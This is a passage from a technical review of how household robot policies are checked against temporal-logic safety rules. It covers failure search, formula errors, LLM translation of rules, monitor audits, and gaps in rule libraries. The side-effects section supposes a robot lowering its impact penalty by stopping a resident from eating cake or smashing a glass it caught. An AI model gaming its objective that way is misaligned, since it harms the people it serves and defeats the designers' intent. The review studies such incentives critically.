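| Peng and colleagues | VLA policies | No | LTLf |

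*ROBOGATE* (2026) comes closest to the kind of search a household robot needs. It samples in two stages, focusing on the boundary where policies start to fail. It varies conditions that matter to a camera-based policy, including lighting from 200 to 2,000 lux, camera tilt of up to 5° and five table materials, along with object size, friction and obstacles. Its architecture includes a simulator, a scenario generator, a scoring program and a monitor for use after deployment, but no temporal-logic formula.

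Falsification research still relies heavily on car examples. Khandait et al. (2026) report in *ARCH-COMP 2026* on a yearly competition whose tools typically use robustness to find inputs that break temporal-logic rules. *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) uses an automatic transmission from that competition, with throttle and brake as the only inputs, as its running example. Learned controllers cause difficulties even in such settings. *When Cyber-Physical Systems Meet AI* (2021) tested AI controllers from seven industrial domains and found that existing falsification methods fell short.

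Computing time is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Mensah and Kress-Gazit measured 23 milliseconds per action for policy and simulation together. At that rate, a rollout of 400 steps takes about 9 seconds and a search of 300 rollouts takes about 46 minutes. Randomness in the policy is a bigger problem, because two runs from the same scene can get different scores and chance may mislead the search. Fixing the random seed during the search avoids this. The engineer can then rerun each counterexample with 20 other seeds to see whether it fails once or nearly every time.

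### Sorting the counterexamples

A negative score can mean that the robot did something dangerous, that the formula forbids something harmless, or that the simulator produced an impossible event. A search finds more impossible events than random testing does, because it looks for the lowest score and a physics glitch can produce a force of thousands of newtons. If the search can place objects freely, it may put a glass partly inside a plate, and the simulator will then push them apart violently before the robot moves. Letting each scene settle for a second and rejecting any that already breaks a clause removes most of these cases.

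A few inexpensive checks help to classify the rest:

| Check | Real hazard | Badly written formula | Simulator artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch the moments around the violation | A person would object | Nobody would object | Objects overlap, jump or vibrate |
| Halve the physics time step | Violation remains | Violation remains | Violation often disappears |
| Move the objects by a few millimetres | Violation usually remains | Violation usually remains | Violation often disappears |
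| Have a careful operator do the same task | Operator can comply | Operator breaks the clause too | Result varies |

None of these checks is conclusive. A real collision can depend on a few millimetres, and an operator may break a clause because the task itself is dangerous. A coarse time step can also hide a hazard instead of creating one. For example, at *ROBOGATE*'s 60 physics steps per second, a one-millisecond knock that averages 400 N could register as only 24 N.

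A faulty success check can mislead a search just as a badly written safety clause can. *Phantom Success, Silent Failure* (2026) tested the success checkers of simulated manipulation benchmarks with targeted simulations and pictures from several angles. It found that some checkers accepted failed runs and some rejected successful ones. Repairing them changed the reported success rates of released policies. A search that minimises the robustness of "the task succeeds" will keep returning to scenes where the checker wrongly rejects a success.

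Real hazards also differ in how likely they are. A violation that occurs when a glass is 2 cm from its usual place deserves attention before one that occurs only on an almost frictionless counter. *Tolerance of reinforcement learning controllers against deviations* accounts for this by searching for small deviations from normal conditions that make a controller break its STL requirement. An engineer could similarly choose, among the violations found, the one whose conditions are closest to those of an ordinary kitchen.

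The best test of a simulated failure is to rebuild the scene and run it on a real arm, but there is little evidence of this kind. Zhou and colleagues built a platform with two real Franka arms to study the gap between simulation and reality, but they list that study as future work. In Peng and colleagues' comparison, simulated and real violation rates were almost uncorrelated, which gives little reason to assume that a simulated counterexample will carry over to a real robot. However, they compared average rates in fixed scenes rather than particular failures found by a search.

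Replaying a counterexample on the real robot requires a comparison group. Suppose the robot knocks over a plastic stand-in for the glass in 6 of 10 replays. If it also does so in 6 of 10 real runs of a similar scene that passed in simulation, the robot is clumsy in both scenes, and the search did not help locate the danger. If it never does so in the 10 runs of the similar scene, the search has probably found a scene that is dangerous on the real robot too.

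## How can an author check that a formula says what was meant?

A failure search soon exposes a formula that is too strict, because it returns runs that nobody would object to. It doesn't expose one that is too loose, because dangerous runs satisfy the formula and are never reported, so an author has to check for this deliberately. The simplest way is to write down a short run that is obviously safe or unsafe and see whether the formula classifies it correctly.

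### Six errors and the runs that expose them

| What the author meant | Formula written | Run that exposes the error | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move slowly while holding the knife | G (knife held and tip slow) | The robot never picks up the knife | False alarm |
| Every released glass settles | F (glass released → glass settled) | The robot releases a glass at step 3 and it rolls off the counter | Missed |
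| Don't release the bowl outside the cabinet | (not released) U (bowl in cabinet) | The run ends with the bowl still in the gripper | False alarm |
| A released cup is still within two seconds | G (released → F[0,2] cup still), in a tool whose windows look back | The robot holds the cup still, lets go, and the cup rolls away | Missed |
| A released cup settles | G (released → F settled) | The robot releases the cup one step before the run ends | False alarm |
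| Never leave a lit hob unattended | hob on → adult in kitchen | The hob is off at step 1, then on with nobody there | Missed |

The glass formula catches nothing because "if released, then settled" is true at any step where the robot releases nothing, and "eventually" needs only one such step. The cup formula with the two-second window is correct in most STL tools. In SPECOLA, though, F refers to the past, so the formula is satisfied by the cup still being in the gripper just before its release.

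Published formulas can also differ from what was meant. Zhan and colleagues describe a test in which a real robot arm heats vegetables in a microwave that already holds an aluminium can. They print the hazard as G (microwave on and metal inside), which is false for any run that starts with the microwave off. The hazard should be written as F (microwave on and metal inside), and the safety rule is its negation. The error may be only in the text, since their checker did flag the unsafe plan.

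Huang and colleagues give ten short templates for SafeManip, but their monitor runs 20 longer formulas because most of the templates, taken literally, would give wrong results on real traces. The grasp template, G (object grasped → (grasp stable U object released)), is violated when a run ends with the robot still holding the object properly. It can also be satisfied when an object slips out of a closing gripper and lands, because the signals may register this as a release. The monitor uses two formulas instead. One uses a weak "until" to require a stable grasp. The other requires every grasp to end in a deliberate release, unless the robot regains its grip before the object has left the gripper.

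The executable formulas also correct two faults in the printed ones. The recovery condition for grasps uses "or" instead of "and", and every "eventually" has a five-second timeout, written as (no timeout) U (object settled). Under the ordinary rules for finite traces, the timeout formula still fails if the run ends three seconds after the release. Anyone who copies it into a standard LTLf tool needs a weak "until" here too.

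### How well people read and write formulas

*Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) studies how people misunderstand LTL. The project began after two of the researchers attended a robot-planning talk whose introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. In three of the surveys, participants translated formulas into English, translated English into formulas, and judged whether a trace satisfied a formula.

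| Participants | Errors when reading formulas | Errors when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students in a logic course | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers who had used LTL | 15% | 28% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out an "always", as in the hob formula. When reading formulas, half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 mistook the strong "until" for the weak one at least once. The questions were about lights on a panel and the parts of a toy locomotive, so a kitchen specification with nested time windows is likely to cause more errors.

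One common wrong answer was G(red) U (not red), meant as "red stays on until it goes off". Greenman and colleagues call this formula unsatisfiable, but under the standard definition of "until" it holds whenever the light is off at the first step, because G(red) then never has to hold. Testing a formula on a one-step run can catch such mistakes, which even specialists make.

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested something closer to reviewing a safety specification. They showed 62 people a game of capture the flag on a grid, along with an STL specification for one team's movements. Participants had to say whether the specification was valid, meaning that every plan satisfying it would win, or whether some satisfying plan would lose, or whether no plan could satisfy it. On average they got 45% of the answers right. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would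 have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognized valid specifications, but they also usually approved ones that allowed a loss, perhaps because they stopped looking once they had found one winning plan. A reviewer of a knife rule could make the same mistake by imagining one careful run that satisfies the formula and not checking whether a careless run also satisfies it.

Experience with formal methods helped a little, but the 13 participants who had it were just as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees did not significantly change accuracy, although people preferred the English. The game was new to everyone, so engineers who know their own robot may do better. Still, an expert's approval is weak evidence that a formula is right if the expert has only read it.

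Training may help with the commonest errors. Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025) built an automated tutor for LTL around the known misconceptions.

### Well-formed, equivalent and right

A language model can write the formula instead, and its output can meet three increasingly strict standards. A formula is well-formed if it obeys the logic's grammar. It is equivalent to a reference formula if both give the same verdict on every trace. It is right if it gives the verdict the household wants on every trace. A program can check the first two, but the third depends on what people meant.

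Zhan and colleagues asked language models to translate household safety rules from English into LTL. The rules came from 91 long tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated home, and the models were also given a list of the simulator's objects, actions and states. A program checked the grammar of each answer, then compared it with a reference formula by looking for a run that satisfied one and violated the other.

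| Model | Syntax errors | Not equivalent | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 0% | 15.6% | 84.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.1% | 17.8% | 82.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 23.4% | 76.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 28.4% | 71.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.0% | 32.1% | 66.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 1.6% | 70.7% | 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.3% | 84.3% | 1.2% |

The published shares don't always add up to 100%. They also appear to leave out tasks where the model gave no usable answer. Counting those as failures would lower DeepSeek-V3.1 to about 79%, below Claude Sonnet 4.

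The larger models make almost no syntax errors, so a syntax check catches almost none of their mistakes. Between 15% and 32% of their formulas are well-formed but mean something different from the reference. An engineer who uses such a formula gets a monitor that runs without error messages but checks the wrong rule.

A mismatch doesn't prove that the model was wrong, because the reference is only one reading of the English. For example, a formula that sensibly requires either a saucepan or a coffee pot on a lit stove wouldn't match the two printed rules, which together require both. Greenman and colleagues ran into the same problem with "Blue will turn on". They meant that the light is on now or later, but some students reasonably wrote that it changes from off to on. Such differences in reading may partly explain why Claude Opus 4.7 scored below the older Claude Sonnet 4.

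The comparison also has to use the same kind of trace as the monitor. Zhan and colleagues use Büchi automata, which represent infinite runs. G F (floor dry) and F G (floor dry) are equivalent on finite traces but differ on infinite runs, where a floor that keeps getting wet and drying again satisfies only the first. For an LTLf monitor, the author should compile both formulas to finite automata and compare those.

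Newer work covers STL. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) translates English in a closed loop but considers only formulas that look forward in time. The benchmark in *ReasonSTL* (2026) also includes signals that rise or fall through a threshold and the backward-looking operator H. Household contact rules, such as the one for releasing a mug onto a shelf, need both. STeP copies each "always" clause into every subtask, so one mistranslated clause would affect the whole plan.

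### Checks a program can run

To check **satisfiability**, a solver compiles the whole specification into an automaton and looks for a path from the start to an accepting state. If there is none, no run can comply. Suppose one clause is G not (knife held and person within 0.30 m), and another defines a handover by G (handing over → knife held and person within 0.30 m). Together, these clauses make handovers impossible, but the specification is still satisfiable because a robot that never hands over a knife can satisfy both. To expose the conflict, the author has to add F (handing over) and run the solver again.

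A clause is redundant if the other clauses already imply it. The solver tests this by searching for a run that satisfies the other clauses but violates this one. Suppose the tip must stay below 0.25 m/s whenever the robot holds a knife, and below 0.50 m/s when it holds one near a person. The first clause already implies the second, and the author has probably swapped the numbers. An LTLf solver will detect the redundancy only if the author states that any speed below 0.25 m/s is also below 0.50 m/s, because it treats the two speed tests as unrelated propositions.

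A program can check a gated clause for vacuous satisfaction by replacing the part after the arrow with "false". If the specification still implies the altered clause, the situation before the arrow can never occur in a run that complies. In the knife example, the two clauses imply G (handing over → false), so this check finds the conflict even if the author never thought of adding a handover. The check also reveals a problem with the glass formula from the first table. F (glass released → false) holds in any run with at least one step at which the robot releases nothing, so "settled" hardly affects the verdict.

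A recorded run can satisfy a clause without testing it, which is called signal vacuity. An author can check for this by replacing the clause's consequent with false. If G (handing over → false) holds on the recording, the robot never handed anything over, and the original clause passed untested. A report should therefore give the number of runs that triggered each clause, since a clause that passed in 1,000 runs may have been tested in only three of them.

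A clause may never trigger because the robot did nothing or because a label is broken. If a video shows a handover but the handover clause didn't trigger, the fault is in the labelling program. The parts after the implication arrow need checking too. In SafeManip, "sanitised" is always false because the simulator has no washing, so deleting it from the contamination rule would change no verdict.

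### Runs for the author to accept or reject

A solver can also produce example runs, and the most useful are those on which two candidate formulas disagree. Given the strong and weak versions of the jar rule, it returns a run in which the open jar stays on the table throughout. The author only has to decide whether that run is safe. Each answer rules out at least one candidate, so the author can narrow four different translations from a language model to one with at most three answers. If all four are wrong, the remaining one will be wrong too, so the author should also try some runs that were not generated from the candidates.

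Greenman and colleagues' surveys give some reason to expect people to judge example runs well. The published counts show 82 errors in 728 judgements about traces, or about 11%, well below the error rates for reading and writing formulas. An author who judges a run against their own intention doesn't have to read a formula. Siu and colleagues recommend showing example runs and asking people to choose between specifications, but they haven't tested whether either improves accuracy.

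Using a language model for this check is risky. Zhan and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 judge simulated runs whose safety was already known. Like the human reviewers, the model approved too readily. It labelled 95% of the safe runs correctly but missed nearly 83% of the unsafe ones, either by calling them safe or by locating the violation in the wrong part of the run.

### When a clause fires on careful demonstrations

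An author can also test a formula on recorded human demonstrations. SafeManip's monitor flagged far fewer violations in the kitchen demonstrations than in the policies' rollouts. The gap was similar on LIBERO, with violations in 0.10% of checks for the demonstrations and 0.8% for the policies. Most violations in the demonstrations involved forbidden contact or touching clean things after raw food.

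A clause that fires on a careful demonstration is suspect, because a careful person presumably avoids real hazards, but there are other possible explanations. Operators steering an arm remotely sometimes clip a cupboard or put things down hard, and Huang and colleagues argue that a violation rate of exactly zero would suggest a monitor that detects nothing. The operator may also not know the rule. Or the simulator may make compliance impossible, as when a task requires handling raw meat and then a clean plate with no way to wash in between. A clause that requires washing is right for a real kitchen, even though every demonstration of that task might break it.

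The author should watch the recording first, then ask the operator to repeat the task with the rule in mind. If the operator can comply easily, the clause can stay. If not, the author needs to change the clause, the task or the simulator.

In SafeManip's audit, a reviewer watched each flagged event on video beside a replay of the simulator state, with a timeline for every predicate. They could confirm the monitor's verdict, dispute it, or mark it unsure or unverifiable. The reviewer agreed with every verdict, which is good evidence against frequent false alarms on demonstrations. But they saw the monitor's verdict before judging, and people tend to approve what they are shown. The audit's 19 passes are also limited evidence against missed violations. Even if they were a random sample, a monitor that wrongly passed 15% of such cases would have about a 5% chance of getting all 19 right.

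Huang and colleagues also varied seven thresholds, one at a time, and counted how many verdicts changed. For six of them, none of 6,680 verdicts changed. Verdicts changed only when they varied the seventh, which sets how long a forbidden contact may last before it counts. Agreement with the reviewer was 100% for every setting of this threshold up to the chosen 20 frames (one second) and fell to 75% at 40 frames, which they take as support for choosing 20.

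The support for the 20-frame limit is weaker than it looks, because the reviewer audited only violations that the monitor had flagged at that limit. A contact that lasts longer than 20 frames also lasts longer than 10, so lowering the limit couldn't remove any of these violations, while raising it was bound to remove some. If the limit had been 10 frames and the reviewer had again confirmed every violation, agreement would probably have started to fall just above 10. To find the right limit, a reviewer would have to judge contacts of many lengths without seeing which ones the monitor had flagged.

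Successful demonstrations also can't show whether a monitor catches violations that operators rarely commit. To test this, the author can ask an operator to break each clause on purpose, for example by tilting a full cup or letting go of a bowl halfway into a cupboard. If the monitor misses 4 of 20 deliberate violations, the author can study those four recordings to find out why.

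## What do hand-written rule sets leave out?

Deliberate violations test whether a monitor catches what its clauses describe. They can't reveal a hazard that has no clause.

Suppose a robot carries a knife to the rack with the tip down, at 0.20 m/s, and never brings the blade within 0.50 m of anyone. On the way, its forearm brushes the hob and turns on a gas tap without lighting the burner, so gas flows into the kitchen. The contact force peaks at 15 N, far below the 140 N limit. The run still satisfies every clause of the knife formula with room to spare.

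On a hob with no cut-off for unlit burners, an unlit 2 kW burner releases about 0.2 cubic metres of natural gas an hour. In a sealed kitchen of 25 cubic metres, the gas takes about six hours to reach 5%, roughly the concentration at which it can explode. After a ten-minute run, the concentration is about 0.13%.

### What a passing run proves

If the monitor passes this run, the trace satisfies every clause on the list. To conclude that the run was safe, an engineer must also assume that every harmful run violates at least one clause. The monitor can't justify that assumption, because its verdict is the same whether the tap is open or shut. Even a million passes don't test the assumption unless somebody also checks those runs for harm that the clauses don't mention, and finding one harmful run among them would refute it.

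If the trace records the tap and the flame, the author can add a clause such as G (tap open → F[0,5] (burner lit or tap closed)). If it records neither, the run with the open tap produces the same trace as an otherwise identical run with the tap shut, so no formula in any logic can tell them apart. Robustness doesn't reveal the open tap either, because a margin of 0.20 m on the distance clause measures only how close the blade came to breaking that clause.

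Adding a missing signal takes much more work than adding a missing clause. SafeVLA-Bench's trial clause on contact torque was quick to add because the simulator had already logged the torque. Fan and colleagues say that developers would need new instrumentation to cover human proximity, spilled contents or exposure to heat, and would have to rerun the policies if they couldn't recover the signal from old recordings.

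### Three libraries against household injuries

The table compares three published rule libraries with some ways people get hurt at home. The rows for burns, falls and poisoning come from the World Health Organization's 2008 *World Report on Child Injury Prevention*, which has a chapter on each. The other rows are hazards that a kitchen robot could easily create. "Indirect" means that a clause might catch an event leading to the injury.

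| Hazard | SafeVLA-Bench | SafeManip | ManiGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting or striking a person | None; the scenes contain no people | Rules cover objects, fixtures and food | Rules cover objects, fixtures and food |
| Burns and fire | None | No heating of unsuitable contents | Indirect; the physics covers contact and fluids, not heat |
| Spills, and falls on a wet floor | Tilt limit only | Poured liquid must reach its container | Closed jars, upright containers, spills in some tasks |
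| Electric shock | Indirect, through tilt | Indirect, through poured liquid | Indirect, through spills |
| Poisoning | None | Raw food touching clean things | Indirect, through closed jars |
| Choking on a small object | Indirect, if the object slips from the gripper | Indirect, if it rolls away after release | Indirect, if the robot drops it |
| Harm that appears hours later | None | Contamination, until the run ends | None after the run ends |

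The libraries cover what happens to objects during the run much better than what happens to people afterwards. Rules in all three might catch a grape that falls on the floor, but not one that the robot puts down neatly within a toddler's reach.

Fan and colleagues derive their clauses from a classification of what can interact with what. In a scene without people, a robot can affect the objects it handles, its surroundings and itself. The classification covers every pair of things in the scene, but it sorts interactions rather than harms. For example, opening the gas tap is an interaction between the robot and its surroundings. Four of the eight clause families belong to that group, but none of the four concerns gas. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that their clauses don't detect every hazard.

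Huang and colleagues drew on the US workplace safety agency's technical manual and the US Food and Drug Administration's food code for SafeManip's rules. That may explain why SafeManip has a detailed hygiene rule but nothing about small children, who are rare in factories and restaurant kitchens. Zhan and colleagues restrict SENTINEL's rules to what current household simulators can represent, which leaves out heat exposure and precise timing.

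Coverage is even narrower for individual tasks. SafeVLA-Bench applies three to seven of its eight clause families to each task, about five on average. When the robot opens a kitchen drawer, the benchmark checks only the limits on peak contact force, joint torque and self-collision. A robot that knocks a cup off the counter with its elbow while opening the drawer still passes if it stays within those limits.

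### Catch-all clauses

An author can try to cover unlisted harms with one broad rule, such as "move no other object more than 5 mm". The author then doesn't have to foresee each specific accident, such as the robot knocking over the salt or dragging the tablecloth. SafeVLA-Bench's bystander clause is a rule of this kind.

The rule forbids a lot of harmless contact. Raising its limit from 5 to 10 mm lowers the average share of unsafe LIBERO rollouts from 21.9% to 19.7%, so about one rollout in 45 counts as unsafe only because something moved 5 to 10 mm, which most residents would never notice. Fan and colleagues also have to switch the rule off for drawers, doors and buttons, as they do for the stove knob.

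The clause also misses changes that involve little movement. If a tap's reference point lies on the axis it turns around, the tap can go from shut to fully open without any displacement the clause would measure. The clause also misses the robot unplugging a fridge at the wall, or opening a bottle of bleach and leaving it in place.

A broader version would forbid any change the task doesn't need. The author would then have to list permitted changes instead of forbidden ones, and for washing a plate these include wetting the sink, warming the tap and using up soap. Omitting one causes a false alarm, which is better than a missed hazard, but the rule still applies only to recorded changes.

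### Health points and damage laws

Another approach is to measure damage, so the specification's author can ignore how it happened. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) gives objects and the robot health scores that start at 100 and fall whenever a step causes damage. An object made of several parts takes the score of its worst part, so a cabinet with a broken door counts as broken.

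For mechanical damage, the program splits each contact force on a part into a component along the part's acceleration, typical of a knock, and a component at right angles to it, typical of a squeeze. It adds up the sizes of the forces of each kind, multiplies the two totals by separate weights and adds the results to get a load. The damage in that step is

damage = rate × max(load − threshold, 0)

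Suppose a wine glass has both weights set to 1, a threshold of 20 N and a rate of 0.5 points per newton (invented values). A one-step knock with a load of 35 N deducts 7.5 points. A squeeze with a load of 24 N deducts only 2 points per step, but destroys the glass after 50 steps. Unlike robustness, the score accounts for duration. The program adds the magnitudes of the forces, so two fingers pressing from opposite sides don't cancel each other out.

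Whether a run counts as safe depends on the constants. In their training experiments, Balaji and colleagues count a run as safe if it completes the task and every object's health stays above 95. The 35 N knock is unsafe because it leaves the glass at 92.5, but with a rate of 0.3 it would leave the glass at 95.5 and count as safe. Halving the simulator's time step without adjusting the rate also doubles the damage from a steady squeeze.

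Each object needs up to ten such constants: four for mechanical damage, four for heat and cold, and two for liquids. A kitchen with 40 objects could therefore need 400. Many objects can share values by material, and Balaji and colleagues suggest that language and vision models could automate much of the process of setting them. *Damage Risk Quantification for Robot Collisions Using Vision-Language Models*, by Kiemel, Öztop and Asfour, provides some evidence on this. They showed models 100 images of an object or substance about to hit a robot and asked them to rate the risk of damage from 0 to 10. The ratings were plausible across eight categories of object but varied between models. Such ratings might help to rank a wine glass above a saucepan, but they don't provide the threshold in newtons that a damage law needs.

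The rules' coverage depends on which objects the program tracks and what the simulator computes. Each of the benchmark's tasks tracks between one and six objects, and only one of its two simulators models heat and liquids. The task of adding wood to a lit fire tracks only the robot, so a rug catching a spark would not lower the score. In the knife run, the open tap doesn't damage the knife, the hob or the robot, so their scores all stay at 100.

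Damage scores can still improve behaviour on the hazards they cover. Balaji and colleagues trained one set of policies on demonstrations in which every object's health stayed at 95 or above, and another on demonstrations whose operators couldn't see the health scores. They ran both sets on a real Franka arm, in 20 trials each, to shelve a cereal box and pour water near a laptop. The policies trained on the high-health demonstrations behaved unsafely in 15% of trials, compared with 75% for the others. As in the preference training on LIBERO, the test included only hazards that the training labels covered, in this case toppled fragile objects and water on the laptop.

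### Penalties for changing the world

Research on side effects tries to avoid listing hazards at all. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room, because its goal doesn't cover vases. One suggestion in the paper is to penalise the robot for its impact on the environment. Measuring that impact requires a baseline to compare the room with, and each obvious choice of baseline has its own problem.

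| The program compares the kitchen with | A case it gets wrong |
|---|---|
| The kitchen at the start | A resident eats the last slice of cake, and the robot could lower its penalty by stopping her |
| The kitchen as it would be if the robot had never acted | The robot catches a glass rolling off the counter, and could lower its penalty by smashing it afterwards |
| The kitchen as it would be if the robot did nothing from this step on | The robot opens a gas tap, and one step later the open tap belongs to the comparison too |

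Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) analyse these baselines in *Penalizing Side Effects Using Stepwise Relative Reachability*. Their penalty is the average, over all possible states, of how much harder each state has become to reach than it would be from the baseline. Smashing a glass gets a large penalty because the robot can no longer reach any state in which the glass is intact. Pushing a bowl 7 mm gets almost no penalty because the robot can push it back, so this method avoids the false alarms of the 5 mm rule. But opening a gas tap also gets a small penalty, because the robot can close it again until the gas ignites.

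*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2020) proposes a penalty for changes in how well the robot could achieve a set of other goals. Suppose those goals are filling the glass, clearing the counter and reaching the door. If the robot does nothing, the values for how well it could achieve them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8. If it breaks the glass, they are 0, 0.4 and 0.8. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences, 0.9 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.0. Somebody still has to choose the goals, or a way of generating them.

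The third baseline in the table has to account for the gas at the step when the tap turns, so the program must predict the outcome six hours ahead, which is 432,000 steps at 20 steps per second. Programs that plan ahead usually discount later steps, and even a factor of 0.99999 per step reduces the weight of an explosion after six hours to about 1.3%. The program also needs a model of how gas builds up in a room. Both papers tested their penalties in small grid worlds, where the program knows or can learn what every action does.

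### Asking the household

A robot could ask before changing anything it is unsure about. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018) study this in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality in Factored MDPs*. The robot has a list of features its actions could change, such as the position of a rug, but doesn't know which changes the user would mind. By default it leaves the uncertain features alone. It can ask about a limited number of them, and chooses the questions that minimise how much worse its final plan could be than the best plan the user would have allowed.

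This means fewer questions, because the robot needn't ask about a rug that none of its useful plans would move. But if it asked 20 questions a day at ten seconds each, the household would still spend about 20 hours a year answering them. People who are interrupted that often may start saying yes without thinking. A resident may let the robot leave the lower cupboard open, forgetting that the bleach is in it.

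The robot also asks only about changes it expects to make. It never planned to touch the gas tap, so it would have had no reason to ask about the tap.

### Looking for missing rules before the run

Engineers in the chemical industry face the same problem and use structured hazard analysis to find hazards nobody has thought of. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team combines each intended step of a process with a fixed set of guide words. The table shows some of them applied to "carry the knife to the rack".

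| Guide word | Question for the team | A possible answer |
|---|---|---|
| No | What if the knife never reaches the rack? | It stays on the edge of the counter |
| Late | What if it arrives much later than planned? | The robot is still holding it when a child comes in |
| Reverse | What if something points or moves the wrong way? | The tip faces up |
| Part of | What if only part of the step happens? | The knife hangs half out of the rack and falls |
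| As well as | What else might the movement do? | The forearm opens a gas tap |

The last row leads the team to the missing rule if somebody knows that the hob has exposed taps. In another method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), the team goes through the commands a controller can give. For each one, they ask what happens if the controller gives it when it shouldn't, fails to give it, gives it at the wrong time, or stops it too soon. For the hob, they would ask what happens if the robot turns on a burner and never turns it off.

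Both methods turn a vague worry into specific questions, but the answers depend on what the team knows. Carter and Smith (2006), in *Safety Hazard Identification on Construction Projects*, measured what share of hazards appeared in the safety documents of three British projects. The figure was 89.9% for a nuclear project, 72.8% for a railway project and 66.5% for a project that combined railway and general construction. Building sites differ from kitchens, and the study's reference list of hazards may have had gaps. Still, if trained teams in a regulated industry miss between a tenth and a third of the known hazards, a robotics group with a list of eight or ten rules has probably missed some too.

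### Can a model notice the hazard?

A vision-language model has been trained on text about gas leaks and bleach, so it might notice hazards that the rule author forgot. IS-Bench, a benchmark by Lu and colleagues, tests this in a household simulator, using 161 scenarios that contain 388 hazards. The model plans the task step by step and has to deal with hazards as they arise. A program checks whether the model takes each precaution at the right point, before or after the risky step. Lu and colleagues found that leading models at the time, including GPT-4o and the Gemini 2.5 series, lacked this kind of awareness. Prompting the models to reason about safety first helped, but often made them less likely to finish the task.

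IS-Bench tests plans and calls to ready-made skills, as Huang and colleagues note in their comparison of benchmarks. A model can therefore get full marks for planning to turn off the hob, even if a real arm would miss the knob. The benchmark also covers only the 388 hazards that its designers thought of and listed, so a model gets no credit for pointing out any others.

The way a test presents a scene can also hide hazards. Before asking a model for a plan, Zhan and colleagues remove objects that seem irrelevant. An object stays if their safety database lists it or if its state differs between the start and the goal. This shortens the prompt, but it also removes any object that the database's curators overlooked and the task doesn't change, so the model can't warn about it.

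### Estimating what the list misses

An engineer can estimate how often unlisted harm occurs by having people review a random sample of the runs that passed every clause. Choosing runs with low robustness instead would favor those that came close to breaking a listed clause, which has little to do with whether they contain an unlisted hazard. Reviewers should write down their objections before they see the clauses, or they will tend to look for hazards the clauses already cover. In SafeManip's video audit, the reviewer judged whether the monitor had applied the existing rules correctly, so the audit does not measure unlisted harm.

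Suppose reviewers watch 200 passing runs and find something harmful in 6 of them. The estimated rate is 3%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1.4% to 6.4%. Reviewers also miss some harmful runs, and the engineer can estimate how often by adding runs with planted hazards, such as a tap left half open. If the reviewers notice 8 of 10 planted hazards, the estimate rises from 6 harmful runs to about 7.5, or 3.8%. This correction is too small if the planted hazards are easier to spot than natural ones.

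Two reviewers working separately can also give a rough estimate of how many kinds of hazard the list lacks. If one finds 12 kinds, the other finds 10, and 6 of these are the same, the estimated total is 12 × 10 / 6 = 20. Together they have named 16, so about four remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. The calculation assumes that the reviewers find hazards independently, but in practice both tend to notice smashed glass and overlook an unplugged fridge, so the number remaining is probably higher than four.

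An easier check is to apply one library's clauses to rollouts that another library passed, much as the contact-torque clause flagged rollouts that the scored clauses had passed. But two libraries written for the same simulators tend to have the same gaps.

None of these estimates includes harm that a reviewer can't see. Video doesn't show gas or a fridge slowly warming up. To find such harm, someone would have to inspect the kitchen after each sampled run, including the taps, plugs and doors, and check again some hours later.
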